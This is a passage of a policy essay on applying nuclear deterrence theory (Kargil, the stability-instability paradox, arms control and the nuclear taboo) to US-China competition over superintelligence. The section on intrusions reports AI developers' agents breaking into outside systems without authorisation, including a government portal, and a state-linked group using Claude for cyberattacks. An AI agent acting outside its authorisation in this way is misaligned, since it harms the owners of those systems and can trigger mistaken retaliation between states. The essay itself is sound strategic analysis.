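In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied a strip of the Indian side 150 kilometres long and 8 to 12 kilometres deep. India fought for about eight weeks to drive them out but did not cross the line. Most scholars considered this an example of the stability–instability paradox, because the fighting was serious but stayed limited.

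Kapur argues that the risk of nuclear war encouraged Pakistan's incursion at Kargil, the reverse of what the stability–instability paradox implies. In Cold War Europe, the Soviet Union seemed to want new borders and had the stronger conventional forces, so a low risk of nuclear war would have helped it. Pakistan also wants to change borders, but it is weaker than India. India had about twice as many combat aircraft and 1.7 times as many tanks, and Kapur calculates that within six weeks it could have had 28 divisions facing Pakistan's 21. If nuclear war had been out of the question, India could have answered Kargil with a full-scale invasion, and Pakistan would have been foolish to start. The danger that such an invasion would turn nuclear protected Pakistan. It also drew in foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped would mediate over Kashmir.

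| Risk that full-scale war turns nuclear | If the stronger state wants change | If the weaker state wants change |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | It may attack (Snyder) | It fears conventional defeat and holds back |
| Substantial | It holds back | It may make limited attacks (Kapur) |

Kapur adds that his account requires small fights to be fairly safe and large ones to be very dangerous. If even a border skirmish were likely to turn nuclear at once, nobody would risk one.

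Kapur's argument about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence about motives is thin. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two explanations of why India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil conflict. Kapur cites the then Indian army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support, while Šumit Ganguly infers that they feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also attributes the absence of a full-scale war to nuclear caution. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes that nuclear weapons led Pakistan to attack.

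India has since become less restrained. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016 to raid militant camps, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan itself. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Each side then attacked the other's air bases, and they stopped fighting on 10 May.

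Both theories can explain the four-day conflict in May. Two nuclear powers struck deep into each other's territory, as Snyder's logic allows, and they stopped quickly, as Jervis would expect if they feared losing control. Both theories explain the series of crises since 1999 less easily, because each crisis changed what the two governments regarded as a limited attack. Kapur had already observed in *South Asia's Unstable Nuclear Decade* that Pakistan's boldness provoked forceful Indian responses. A threshold that holds in one crisis may therefore not hold in the next.

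### What would become safer under AI deterrence

If MAIM deterred both the United States and China from starting an intelligence recursion, then by Snyder's logic each could be more aggressive in ways that stopped short of starting one. Either country could steal the other's methods, smuggle chips or break into the other's computer networks without much fear that the dispute would end in a war over superintelligence.

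Kapur's version may fit AI better, because the state that is behind has more reason to steal. A leading state with stronger cyber forces and more ways to apply economic pressure might want to punish theft severely, but hold back because a severe response could escalate to attacks on data centres and then to war between nuclear powers. In that case, the risk of escalation protects the thief, and reducing that risk would expose the thief to punishment and might reduce theft. Snyder's logic predicts the opposite, so a government that wants less theft cannot tell from theory alone whether to make AI deterrence firmer.

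Low-level conflict also plays a different role in MAIM than in MAD. Small wars were an unwanted side effect of MAD, and either superpower could have given them up without weakening its nuclear threat. Under MAIM, espionage and covert sabotage are the lowest steps of the escalation ladder and the ordinary means of enforcement. Some lower-level instability is therefore part of the design, because a state has to spy on its rival's projects to know when to act and may have to break into those projects' networks beforehand to be able to act.

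### US–China competition short of attack

The United States and China already compete in most of these ways.

In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. They said he began copying files in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Both claims come from competitors, and distillation through paid accounts is closer to a breach of contract than to burglary.

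*Export controls and smuggling.* In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines used to make them, to China. Smugglers responded to the resulting shortage, and in December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

In February 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of power, water and transport operators so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. The hackers had been inside some of the networks for at least five years. China makes similar accusations. In 2022 it said the American National Security Agency had hacked a university in Xi'an.

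None of this can have resulted from a declared AI deterrent, because it all began before *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed one in March 2025. There are simpler explanations. Companies copy better products, smugglers seek profit, and states spied on each other long before either kind of deterrence existed. Nuclear deterrence may help keep the rivalry below the level of open attack, but this is uncertain because countries that are not nuclear rivals also steal secrets and restrict exports.

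Bell and Miller's work suggests how to avoid blaming deterrence for hostility that preceded it. If governments did adopt MAIM, we would need to ask whether theft and intrusion rose above the level expected from their earlier conduct. With only one pair of leading rivals and no comparable pair without AI deterrence, the answer would be even less certain than it is for nuclear weapons. Current behaviour better supports the more modest claim that low-level conflict is already common, so any AI deterrent would begin in the middle of one.

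### When small acts move the threshold closer

Seizing a few mountain ridges at Kargil did not bring Pakistan any closer to being able to destroy India's nuclear forces, whereas much of the AI conduct that falls below the threshold for retaliation does affect how close a country is to superintelligence.

| Conduct | Effect on the distance to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Stealing methods or models | Brings the thief closer |
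| Copying model outputs | Brings the copier closer, though perhaps less than theft would |
| Smuggling chips | Gives the buyer more compute |
| Export controls | Hold the target back |
| Intrusion into power and water networks | None directly, but the access could serve for sabotage |

This allows salami tactics, in which a state makes a large gain through a series of steps, each too small to fight over. Suppose each theft shortens the thief's route to superintelligence by two months and does the victim 5 units of harm, while serious retaliation would do the victim 20. No single theft is worth retaliating against, but six thefts do 30 units of harm and shorten the thief's route by a year. The victim would have to threaten a response to the total, and since AI thresholds are hard to see, the two governments would probably disagree about what the total was.

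Stealing models can bring a follower up to the leader's level but not past it, because a thief can copy only what the victim has. If deterrence keeps the leader well short of a recursion, theft alone will not get the follower there. Smuggled chips do not have this limit, because a country can use them for work that its rival has not done. In this respect, smuggling chips threatens a stand-off more than stealing models does.

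Theft could even reassure the state that is behind in AI by narrowing the gap it fears. Export controls have the opposite effect. An American official may see them as a peaceful alternative to sabotage, but under the bargaining model, a Chinese leader who expects them to widen the American lead permanently has a stronger motive for preventive attack. Export controls may therefore strain deterrence more than some of the crimes in the table, even though they are the most orderly and legal item in it.

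### Intrusions with no state behind them

Nuclear rivals could usually tell who had started a small conflict, even when one side lied about it. Pakistan claimed that only irregular fighters had crossed the Line of Control at Kargil, but they were soldiers of its Northern Light Infantry. The Pakistani government later admitted that its forces had entered Indian territory, though it maintained that they did so only after the fighting had begun.

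AI makes the question harder because a capable intruder may now be software acting outside its instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. A government had apparently chosen those targets. But no government ordered the intrusions in 2026 in which AI developers' own agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal.

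An investigator who finds an AI agent inside a network may be able to identify the model, and perhaps the company that built it, but that would not establish whether a state sent it. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese AI laboratory during an unrelated task. Chinese officials would see a skilled intrusion into the kind of place that, under MAIM, they should expect the United States to sabotage. The company could explain that its agent had misbehaved, but a government covering up an attack would give the same explanation.

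The danger grows with the number of incidents. If such agents broke into sensitive foreign systems ten times a year, and each intrusion had a two per cent chance of provoking retaliation against the wrong government, the chance of at least one mistaken retaliation in a year would be about 18 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk is a reason against promising massive retaliation for any attack on an AI project, since such a promise is safest when whoever is responsible for an attack can decide against it.

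Accidents also give saboteurs an excuse. Once everyone knows that agents sometimes break into systems on their own, a government can send one deliberately and call it a malfunction. Victims may then treat every malfunction as deliberate or leave real attacks unanswered. Holding each state responsible for what its companies' agents do would remove the excuse and give governments a reason to supervise developers, but it would also turn a company's mistake into an international dispute. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 lets them report an escaped agent quickly. To be believed, the reporting government would probably have to hand over the agent's logs, which might reveal how the developer's most advanced systems work.

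## Economic data: civilian nuclear power and the AI economy as barriers to restraint

Any agreement to restrain AI would mostly restrict companies, which own the models and data centres and have customers to serve. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons while the civilian nuclear power industry grew. Whether they could restrain dangerous AI activity while the commercial industry grows depends on how much ordinary business they would have to restrict, and on whether they could distinguish it from the dangerous activity.

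### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for medicine, farming and electricity. His Atoms for Peace policy led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the United States supplied reactors and training to dozens of countries. Civilian nuclear aid sometimes had military consequences. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

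The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the policy into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the treaty's members to sharing the technology. A country could therefore give up the bomb without giving up any of its nuclear power industry. Just over 400 reactors in about 30 countries now generate around nine per cent of the world's electricity.

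The bargain was possible because power stations and bombs need different materials. An ordinary power station runs on uranium in which 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. To get bomb material, a country has to enrich uranium much further or reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium, so inspectors concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants. Most countries with nuclear power have neither, because they buy their fuel from abroad.

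Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than their enrichment levels of about 4 and 90 per cent suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Reaching 4 per cent means removing about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms, and going on to 90 per cent means removing only about 167 more. The same plant can do both. Inspectors inside can tell which it is doing by measuring the enrichment and accounting for the material, but nobody can reliably tell from outside.

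Governments accepted such inspections because the inspections revealed little beyond nuclear technology. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear secrets were at risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since this gave Moscow less reason to attack. MAIM's proponents hope that inspecting data centres would reassure rivals in the same way.

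### What the AI economy has at stake

The nuclear industry grew out of a government weapons programme, whereas private companies have led AI development. They are also investing far more. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) collects the spending plans of the four biggest investors, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* give figures from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026.

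| Measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by the four companies for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts, unaudited |
| Their capital spending from July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Quarterly results, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which auditors must check |
| Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Half-year accounts, normally unaudited |
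| Companies that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year | More than half of the Fortune 500 | Anthropic's own count, unaudited |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, October 2025 | 800 million | OpenAI's own count, unaudited |

The spending plans overstate investment in AI somewhat, because Amazon's plan also covers warehouses. Even so, they exceed worldwide investment in nuclear power, which is only in the tens of billions of dollars a year. The customer count shows that large companies pay for AI, but not how much they depend on it, since a company could probably do without a service that costs it $100,000 a year.

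Long contracts make restraint expensive for AI developers. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic has promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing over a decade, and many of the agreements require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total nearer $800 billion. The lower figure averages $50 billion a year, while annual revenue at the average rate of early 2026 would be about $33 billion. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, so it could survive a short pause. But it could not meet these commitments indefinitely if its business stopped growing.

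Not all the financial incentives in AI favour racing. Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet had a combined negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that their investments exceeded the cash from their operations by that amount. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, gives these figures and adds that the stock market value of the four big investors fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results. Shareholders who dislike the spending might welcome a limit on every competitor, but they would be much less likely to welcome one that applied only to their own company.

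### Why AI may be the hardest case for arms control

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so calling AI dual-use does little to explain why it would be hard to control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

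Low distinguishability means governments need more inspection to catch cheating. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because an inspector checking one thing will learn about many others. Governments can usually cope with either problem alone.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships and combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production | Cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s, AI |

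Large guns and heavy armour distinguish warships from civilian ships, so the naval powers could agree on limits in 1922 without inspecting each other's shipyards. Nuclear fuel plants can serve civilian or military purposes, so they need inspectors, but a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases where an agreement needs intrusive inspection, but inspection would reveal too much for any government to allow it.

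Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons show how this happens. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Close inspection would have helped, but by then satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that American officials considered the loss of secrecy unacceptable. Political hostility also contributed, but the two governments agreed on missile limits during the same years.

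Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. A company's logistics software can plan deliveries or military supplies, and they think retraining a model for a military task could take hours, whereas converting older technologies took months. Inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms and training data to check what it is for, which could reveal secrets about every product and weapon that uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

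The historical evidence for the dead zone fits AI imperfectly. It comes from weapons and their delivery vehicles, and it leaves out enabling technologies such as microchips and electricity, which states have had little reason to limit by treaty. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so they are extending the pattern to a kind of case it was not drawn from. States may also have far more to gain from restraining superintelligence than they had from restraining electricity. That would give them a stronger motive to accept inspections, but the inspections would reveal just as much.

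Another way out of the dead zone is to forbid behaviour instead of capabilities. A ban on destroying satellites, for example, can be verified without inspecting them. MAD also responds to behaviour, though only after the harm is done. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it does any harm, so it has the inspection problem that MAD avoids.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel and agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Governments could then still see what weapons their rivals had and negotiate limits on some of them, but the cartel would not try to limit AI itself. Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between the United States and China alone would be too narrow, because other states and private companies also decide how people use the technology.

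The members might require military systems to

- carry a digital watermark that identifies them as military,
- run on separate hardware and networks,
- explain their decisions in a form that people can check, and
- undergo regular audits.

Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to receive advanced military AI from its members. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members demand safeguards from countries that buy their nuclear technology. India could not buy from them until it won an exemption in 2008.

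Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies have joined schemes of this sort before. Some customers pay more for certified goods, such as wood from sustainably managed forests. Exclusion can be costly. American chemical companies stood to lose $600 million a year if shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also provide services that no company could, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process against trade in conflict diamonds.

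These incentives may be too weak for AI. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so threatening to end its military contracts would give governments only limited influence over it. The most important AI companies would have to give up more than a sawmill does when it changes suppliers.

A more basic flaw is that a watermark can show that a system is military, but its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian. A government that wanted to hide military work would also use an unmarked commercial model. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US armed forces have already run Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, on Amazon's cloud service for some intelligence tasks. The cartel would therefore have to undo existing military use of commercial AI as well as prevent more of it.

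Vaynman and Volpe admit that their cartel would work only if cheating brought a limited, short-lived advantage, the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its adversaries, and the rules did not expose companies' most valuable secrets. The first two conditions exclude the danger that MAIM addresses, which is that a lead in AI could be decisive. Members would cheat if that danger were real, and without it there would be much less need to threaten anyone's project.

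The cartel would not prevent superintelligence, because a company could train a superintelligent system in a civilian data centre for civilian customers without breaking any rule about military systems. The proposal is better suited to the useful but separate task of making AI-enabled weapons easier to count.

### How economic ties affect restraint and attack

The size of the AI economy also makes attacking it riskier. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, points out that crippling the American AI industry by force would take much more than a few strikes with low casualties. An attack large enough to work would therefore look like the start of a major war. It would also harm customers in many countries, including some whose support the attacker might want.

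Cutting off trade would also cost the United States and China far more than it would have cost the United States and the Soviet Union. US-Soviet trade never exceeded a few billion dollars a year, while the United States and China exchanged goods worth about $580 billion in 2024. American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, close to the Chinese coast, and manufacturers almost everywhere depend on rare-earth metals that China refines. Chinese chipmakers need machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

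Such dependence can restrain both governments. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, and the United States threatened to add a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within weeks both had suspended their measures. Each could hurt the other's economy without using military force, which makes such threats more believable than nuclear ones, though much milder.

Economic vulnerability is also easier to escape than nuclear vulnerability. Kent found that no affordable defence would protect American cities, but a country can build its own chip factories and refineries within years, and both governments are trying to do so. Each use of the threat gives the target another reason to become independent. Close economic ties do not guarantee peace either, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

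The main difficulty for MAIM is that anything that discourages a rival from attacking also makes its threat to attack less believable. In the earlier example of a stable equilibrium, the rival expected to lose 20 by attempting sabotage, and its threat was believable only while that loss stayed below 60. If the collapse of trade added another 50, the expected loss would reach 70, the threat would no longer be believable, and the leader would race.

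Economic pressure at home could lead the leader to race even if the threat of sabotage remained believable. In that example, the slower route was worth 40 to the leader and racing under that threat was worth 30. If unpaid contracts and falling share prices reduced the value of the slower route to 25, the leader would race. Economic ties may therefore make a war over AI less likely but a bid for superintelligence more likely.

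### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during a barrage against several Gulf states, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran was responding to the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Kahn writes that this was probably the first time anyone had deliberately targeted data centres from the air in a war.

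The sites Iran struck provided ordinary cloud computing, and the outages affected banks, payments and delivery apps. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Iran was not trying to stop an AGI project. It is not known whether the strikes affected any American military work.

The attack shows how shared use can put civilians at risk. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves both a bank and an army may meet that test, and the bank's customers have no way of knowing. Moving military AI onto separate hardware, as Vaynman and Volpe propose, would not only help arms control but also give an enemy less reason to hit commercial sites.

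Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region. But *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the disruption as localised and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Such strikes might disrupt a frontier training project more, because it needs a very large number of closely connected chips and few other sites could host it.

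The strikes are a weak precedent for MAIM. They show that a government already at war will attack commercial data centres belonging to a company from a nuclear-armed country, but these data centres were not on American soil. A Chinese or American government considering a peacetime attack on the other's mainland would face a far graver decision.

### Whether restraint could stop at a few frontier projects

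Supporters of restraint can reply that an agreement need not restrict most of the AI economy. It could concentrate on the few projects that train the most capable models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require inspectors to watch every power station equally closely. Banks, hospitals and delivery companies could keep using the models they already had. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that rivals threaten only an intelligence recursion and leave slower work alone.

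Limiting a halt to frontier training would greatly reduce its economic cost. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their spending goes into frontier training, but if it were a tenth, a halt would affect about $73 billion of the $730 billion that the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026. Existing customers would lose only the improvements they had expected. Governments could also inspect every frontier training project because there are few of them, whereas they could not inspect every company that uses AI.

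But the frontier projects matter to their owners far more than their share of spending suggests. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace, but Mowshowitz concludes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, even an agreement that banned only recursive self-improvement would forbid what a leading developer is counting on.

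AI also lacks the gap that separates reactor fuel from bomb material. Ordinary power stations have no use for uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so civilian demand stops well short of the dangerous level. Civilian demand for AI has no such stopping point, because a model that is better at research, programming or planning is worth more to drug companies as well as to armies. Any limit that governments set on AI capabilities would block products that people wanted to buy, and the pressure to raise it would grow as the products just beyond it improved.

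A data centre built to answer customers' questions could instead run the many AI researchers that an intelligence recursion needs. Inspectors who watched only training projects might miss this, but if they watched all large data centres, they would again be inspecting those that serve banks and hospitals. Open release adds to the problem, because a halt at a few companies would not affect anyone who had already downloaded a capable model. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, credits much of AI's recent progress to such sharing and notes that the Trump administration supports it as a way to spread American technology.

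A limit on the largest projects would still be better than no limit. It would probably have to cover how companies use their biggest data centres as well as what they train there, and governments would have to compensate developers or restrict all of them at once. The nuclear bargain required neither, because a country could give up the bomb without depriving its electricity customers of anything they wanted.

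## Surveys and the history of a norm: the nuclear taboo and bids for superintelligence

States sometimes show restraint without a treaty or inspectors. The nuclear powers have never accepted a legal ban on using nuclear weapons, yet none has used one in war since August 1945, even against enemies that could not have retaliated with their own. Many scholars attribute this partly to the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using these weapons is unacceptable. If governments came to regard a bid for superintelligence as equally unacceptable, they would have less need to threaten each other's AI projects.

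### Where the taboo came from

In the 1950s many American leaders expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicting in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as "people could lay their hands upon them". John Foster Dulles, secretary of state, thought small battlefield weapons would inevitably gain conventional status.

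Tannenwald defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It consists of the belief that such use is wrong, so a record of non-use is only evidence of it. The line is bright because anyone who imagines crossing it expects the world to be different afterward. She does not think the line was natural, though. Military officers had long argued that a weapon is neutral and that only its use can be right or wrong. People had to be persuaded that nuclear weapons were different, and later that the rule covered small ones as well as large ones.

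Several things helped to create the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the bomb did to people, and in 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb pressed for a ban. The Soviet Union, whose arsenal was far smaller than the American one, supported the campaign partly to embarrass its rival. Some leaders also felt revulsion at the bomb. In 1948 President Truman told his advisers that it was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Each war that ended without a nuclear attack also made any later attack look like a bigger break with the past.

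The United States resisted the taboo for years because it would undercut its right to rely on nuclear weapons for its own security. Tannenwald adds that the stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed. If she is right, a norm can form against the wishes of the leading power and before mutual vulnerability makes restraint obviously sensible, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a norm about AI.

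### A taboo or a tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul's explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons relies less on morality. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, in The Strategist, summarises his argument that the consequences of nuclear use are so horrendous that any state responsible would suffer great damage to its reputation, so governments deter themselves. A review of Paul, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the decision-makers he describes worry less about breaking a moral rule than about antagonising other states.

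One episode fits both accounts. On 30 November 1950, Truman told reporters that using the bomb in Korea was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide. According to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), this was untrue, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to implore Truman not to use the bomb. Attlee's alarm may have been moral, but for Truman the trouble it caused with an ally was a practical problem.

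Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, says that deterrence, the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, is either wrong or incomplete. Her later book of the same name examines Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation by the enemy cannot fully explain American restraint in those wars. But the restraint was not necessarily moral, because concern about allies or about setting a precedent could have had the same effect.

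Strictly speaking, a taboo rules out even discussing a breach, but nuclear states have written detailed plans for nuclear war and considered using the bomb in several crises. Tannenwald accepts that the nuclear prohibition differs from other taboos because it allows states to possess the weapons and prepare to use them. She replies that leaders have called it a taboo since the early 1950s, and that people who believe a rule exists behave accordingly.

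If the non-use of nuclear weapons is a tradition, any use would end it, according to an essay from the Stimson Center. If it is a moral rule, it could survive a violation, as the rule against murder does, though nobody can be sure it would.

### Asking the public

Surveys can test whether most people regard nuclear use as unthinkable. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave Americans mock news stories about terrorists building an atomic bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and varied how well a nuclear strike would work compared with a conventional one. When the two were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its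 allies. This concern is closer to Paul's prudence than to moral horror.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. In July 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, more than 10,000 American service members had already died in the scenario, and invading Iran would probably kill another 20,000. The president could instead attack an Iranian city from the air, and the attack described varied among respondents.

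| Attack in the story | Iranian civilians killed | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 60% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Almost 60% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | Higher than for either nuclear attack |

Sagan gave the two nuclear figures in a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017). A twentyfold rise in deaths made no statistically significant difference to approval. At the same death toll, respondents were somewhat more willing to approve of conventional bombs, so the nuclear weapon put some people off, but too few to create a majority against it. More than 40 per cent backed a nuclear strike even when the scenario included the option of a negotiated end to the war.

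Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) explains why earlier polls seemed to show a growing taboo. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and by 2015 46 per cent thought them right. Those polls had not asked people to weigh the bombing against the lives of American soldiers. When Sagan and Valentino did, a clear majority again supported the bomb. War on the Rocks reports a similar change in answers to a more detailed question that also left out this trade-off. The share opposed to dropping any bomb on Japan rose from 4.5 per cent in 1945 to 14.4 per cent in 2015, and the share who would have preferred a demonstration over an empty area rose from 13.8 to 31.6 per cent.

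Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear use. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports a similar experiment in four countries. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In every country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the alternatives, and support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose.

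Schwartz (2024) asked whether people judge a nuclear attack differently when another country carries it out. He ran four experiments in 2021 and randomly varied the attacker.

| Respondents | Story | Possible attackers |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 Americans | Strike on an Islamic State atomic laboratory, 1,000 civilians dead | United States, France, Russia, Pakistan |
| About 900 Americans | Strike on Iran to force its surrender, 100,000 civilians dead | United States, Israel |
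| Over 650 Indians | The laboratory | India, United States, Pakistan |
| Over 900 Americans | The laboratory, with a nuclear or conventional strike | United States, Russia |

Approval was high for every attacker, and respondents were no less likely to approve when an ally or partner attacked than when their own country did. They were less likely to approve when an unfriendly country carried out the same attack for the same reason. This was also true of conventional strikes, so it reflects whom people trust with force more than what they think of nuclear weapons. The finding about allies is a little less firm than it sounds, because with around 200 people in each group and approval near 50 per cent, only a difference of about ten percentage points or more would be statistically significant.

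Other studies found stronger restraint. Schwartz describes work by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco in which Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO. Lauren Sukin found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Support also falls when people read vivid descriptions of the victims, hear leaders speak against nuclear use, or think about ethics before they answer.

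Schwartz calls the Russian, American and Korean results an easy test of the taboo, because the enemy in each scenario could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The objection is fair if the aim is to separate the taboo from deterrence. It matters less for a confrontation between the United States and China, because each really could retaliate and their leaders would face a mixture of revulsion and fear.

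### What a survey can show about leaders

Survey respondents do not have to order a nuclear strike themselves. They also accept the scenario's premises, such as that the bomb will probably end the war, while a president would hear advisers disagree about that. The United States lost about 58,000 service members in Vietnam, nearly three times as many as in the hypothetical invasion of Iran, and no president used a nuclear weapon. Perhaps the presidents felt a taboo that the public does not, or perhaps nobody could assure them that a nuclear strike would work.

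The choices offered also affect the answers. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery criticised Sagan and Valentino for offering only a nuclear strike or a costly ground war, and Schwartz added the option of withdrawing. He also asked which option people preferred, because someone may approve of a president's decision afterwards without having wanted it. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the invented scenarios lack real political stakes. Their experiment, run before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons.

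Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion would probably not seriously constrain a president in the middle of a war. However, *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) cites studies in which political and military leaders did respond to public opinion about the use of force, including nuclear strikes. These findings are compatible, since public opinion restrains even an attentive leader only if that leader expects opposition. According to Schwartz, believers in the taboo also expect it to work through the leader's own conscience and the opinion of the rest of the world, neither of which a national survey measures.

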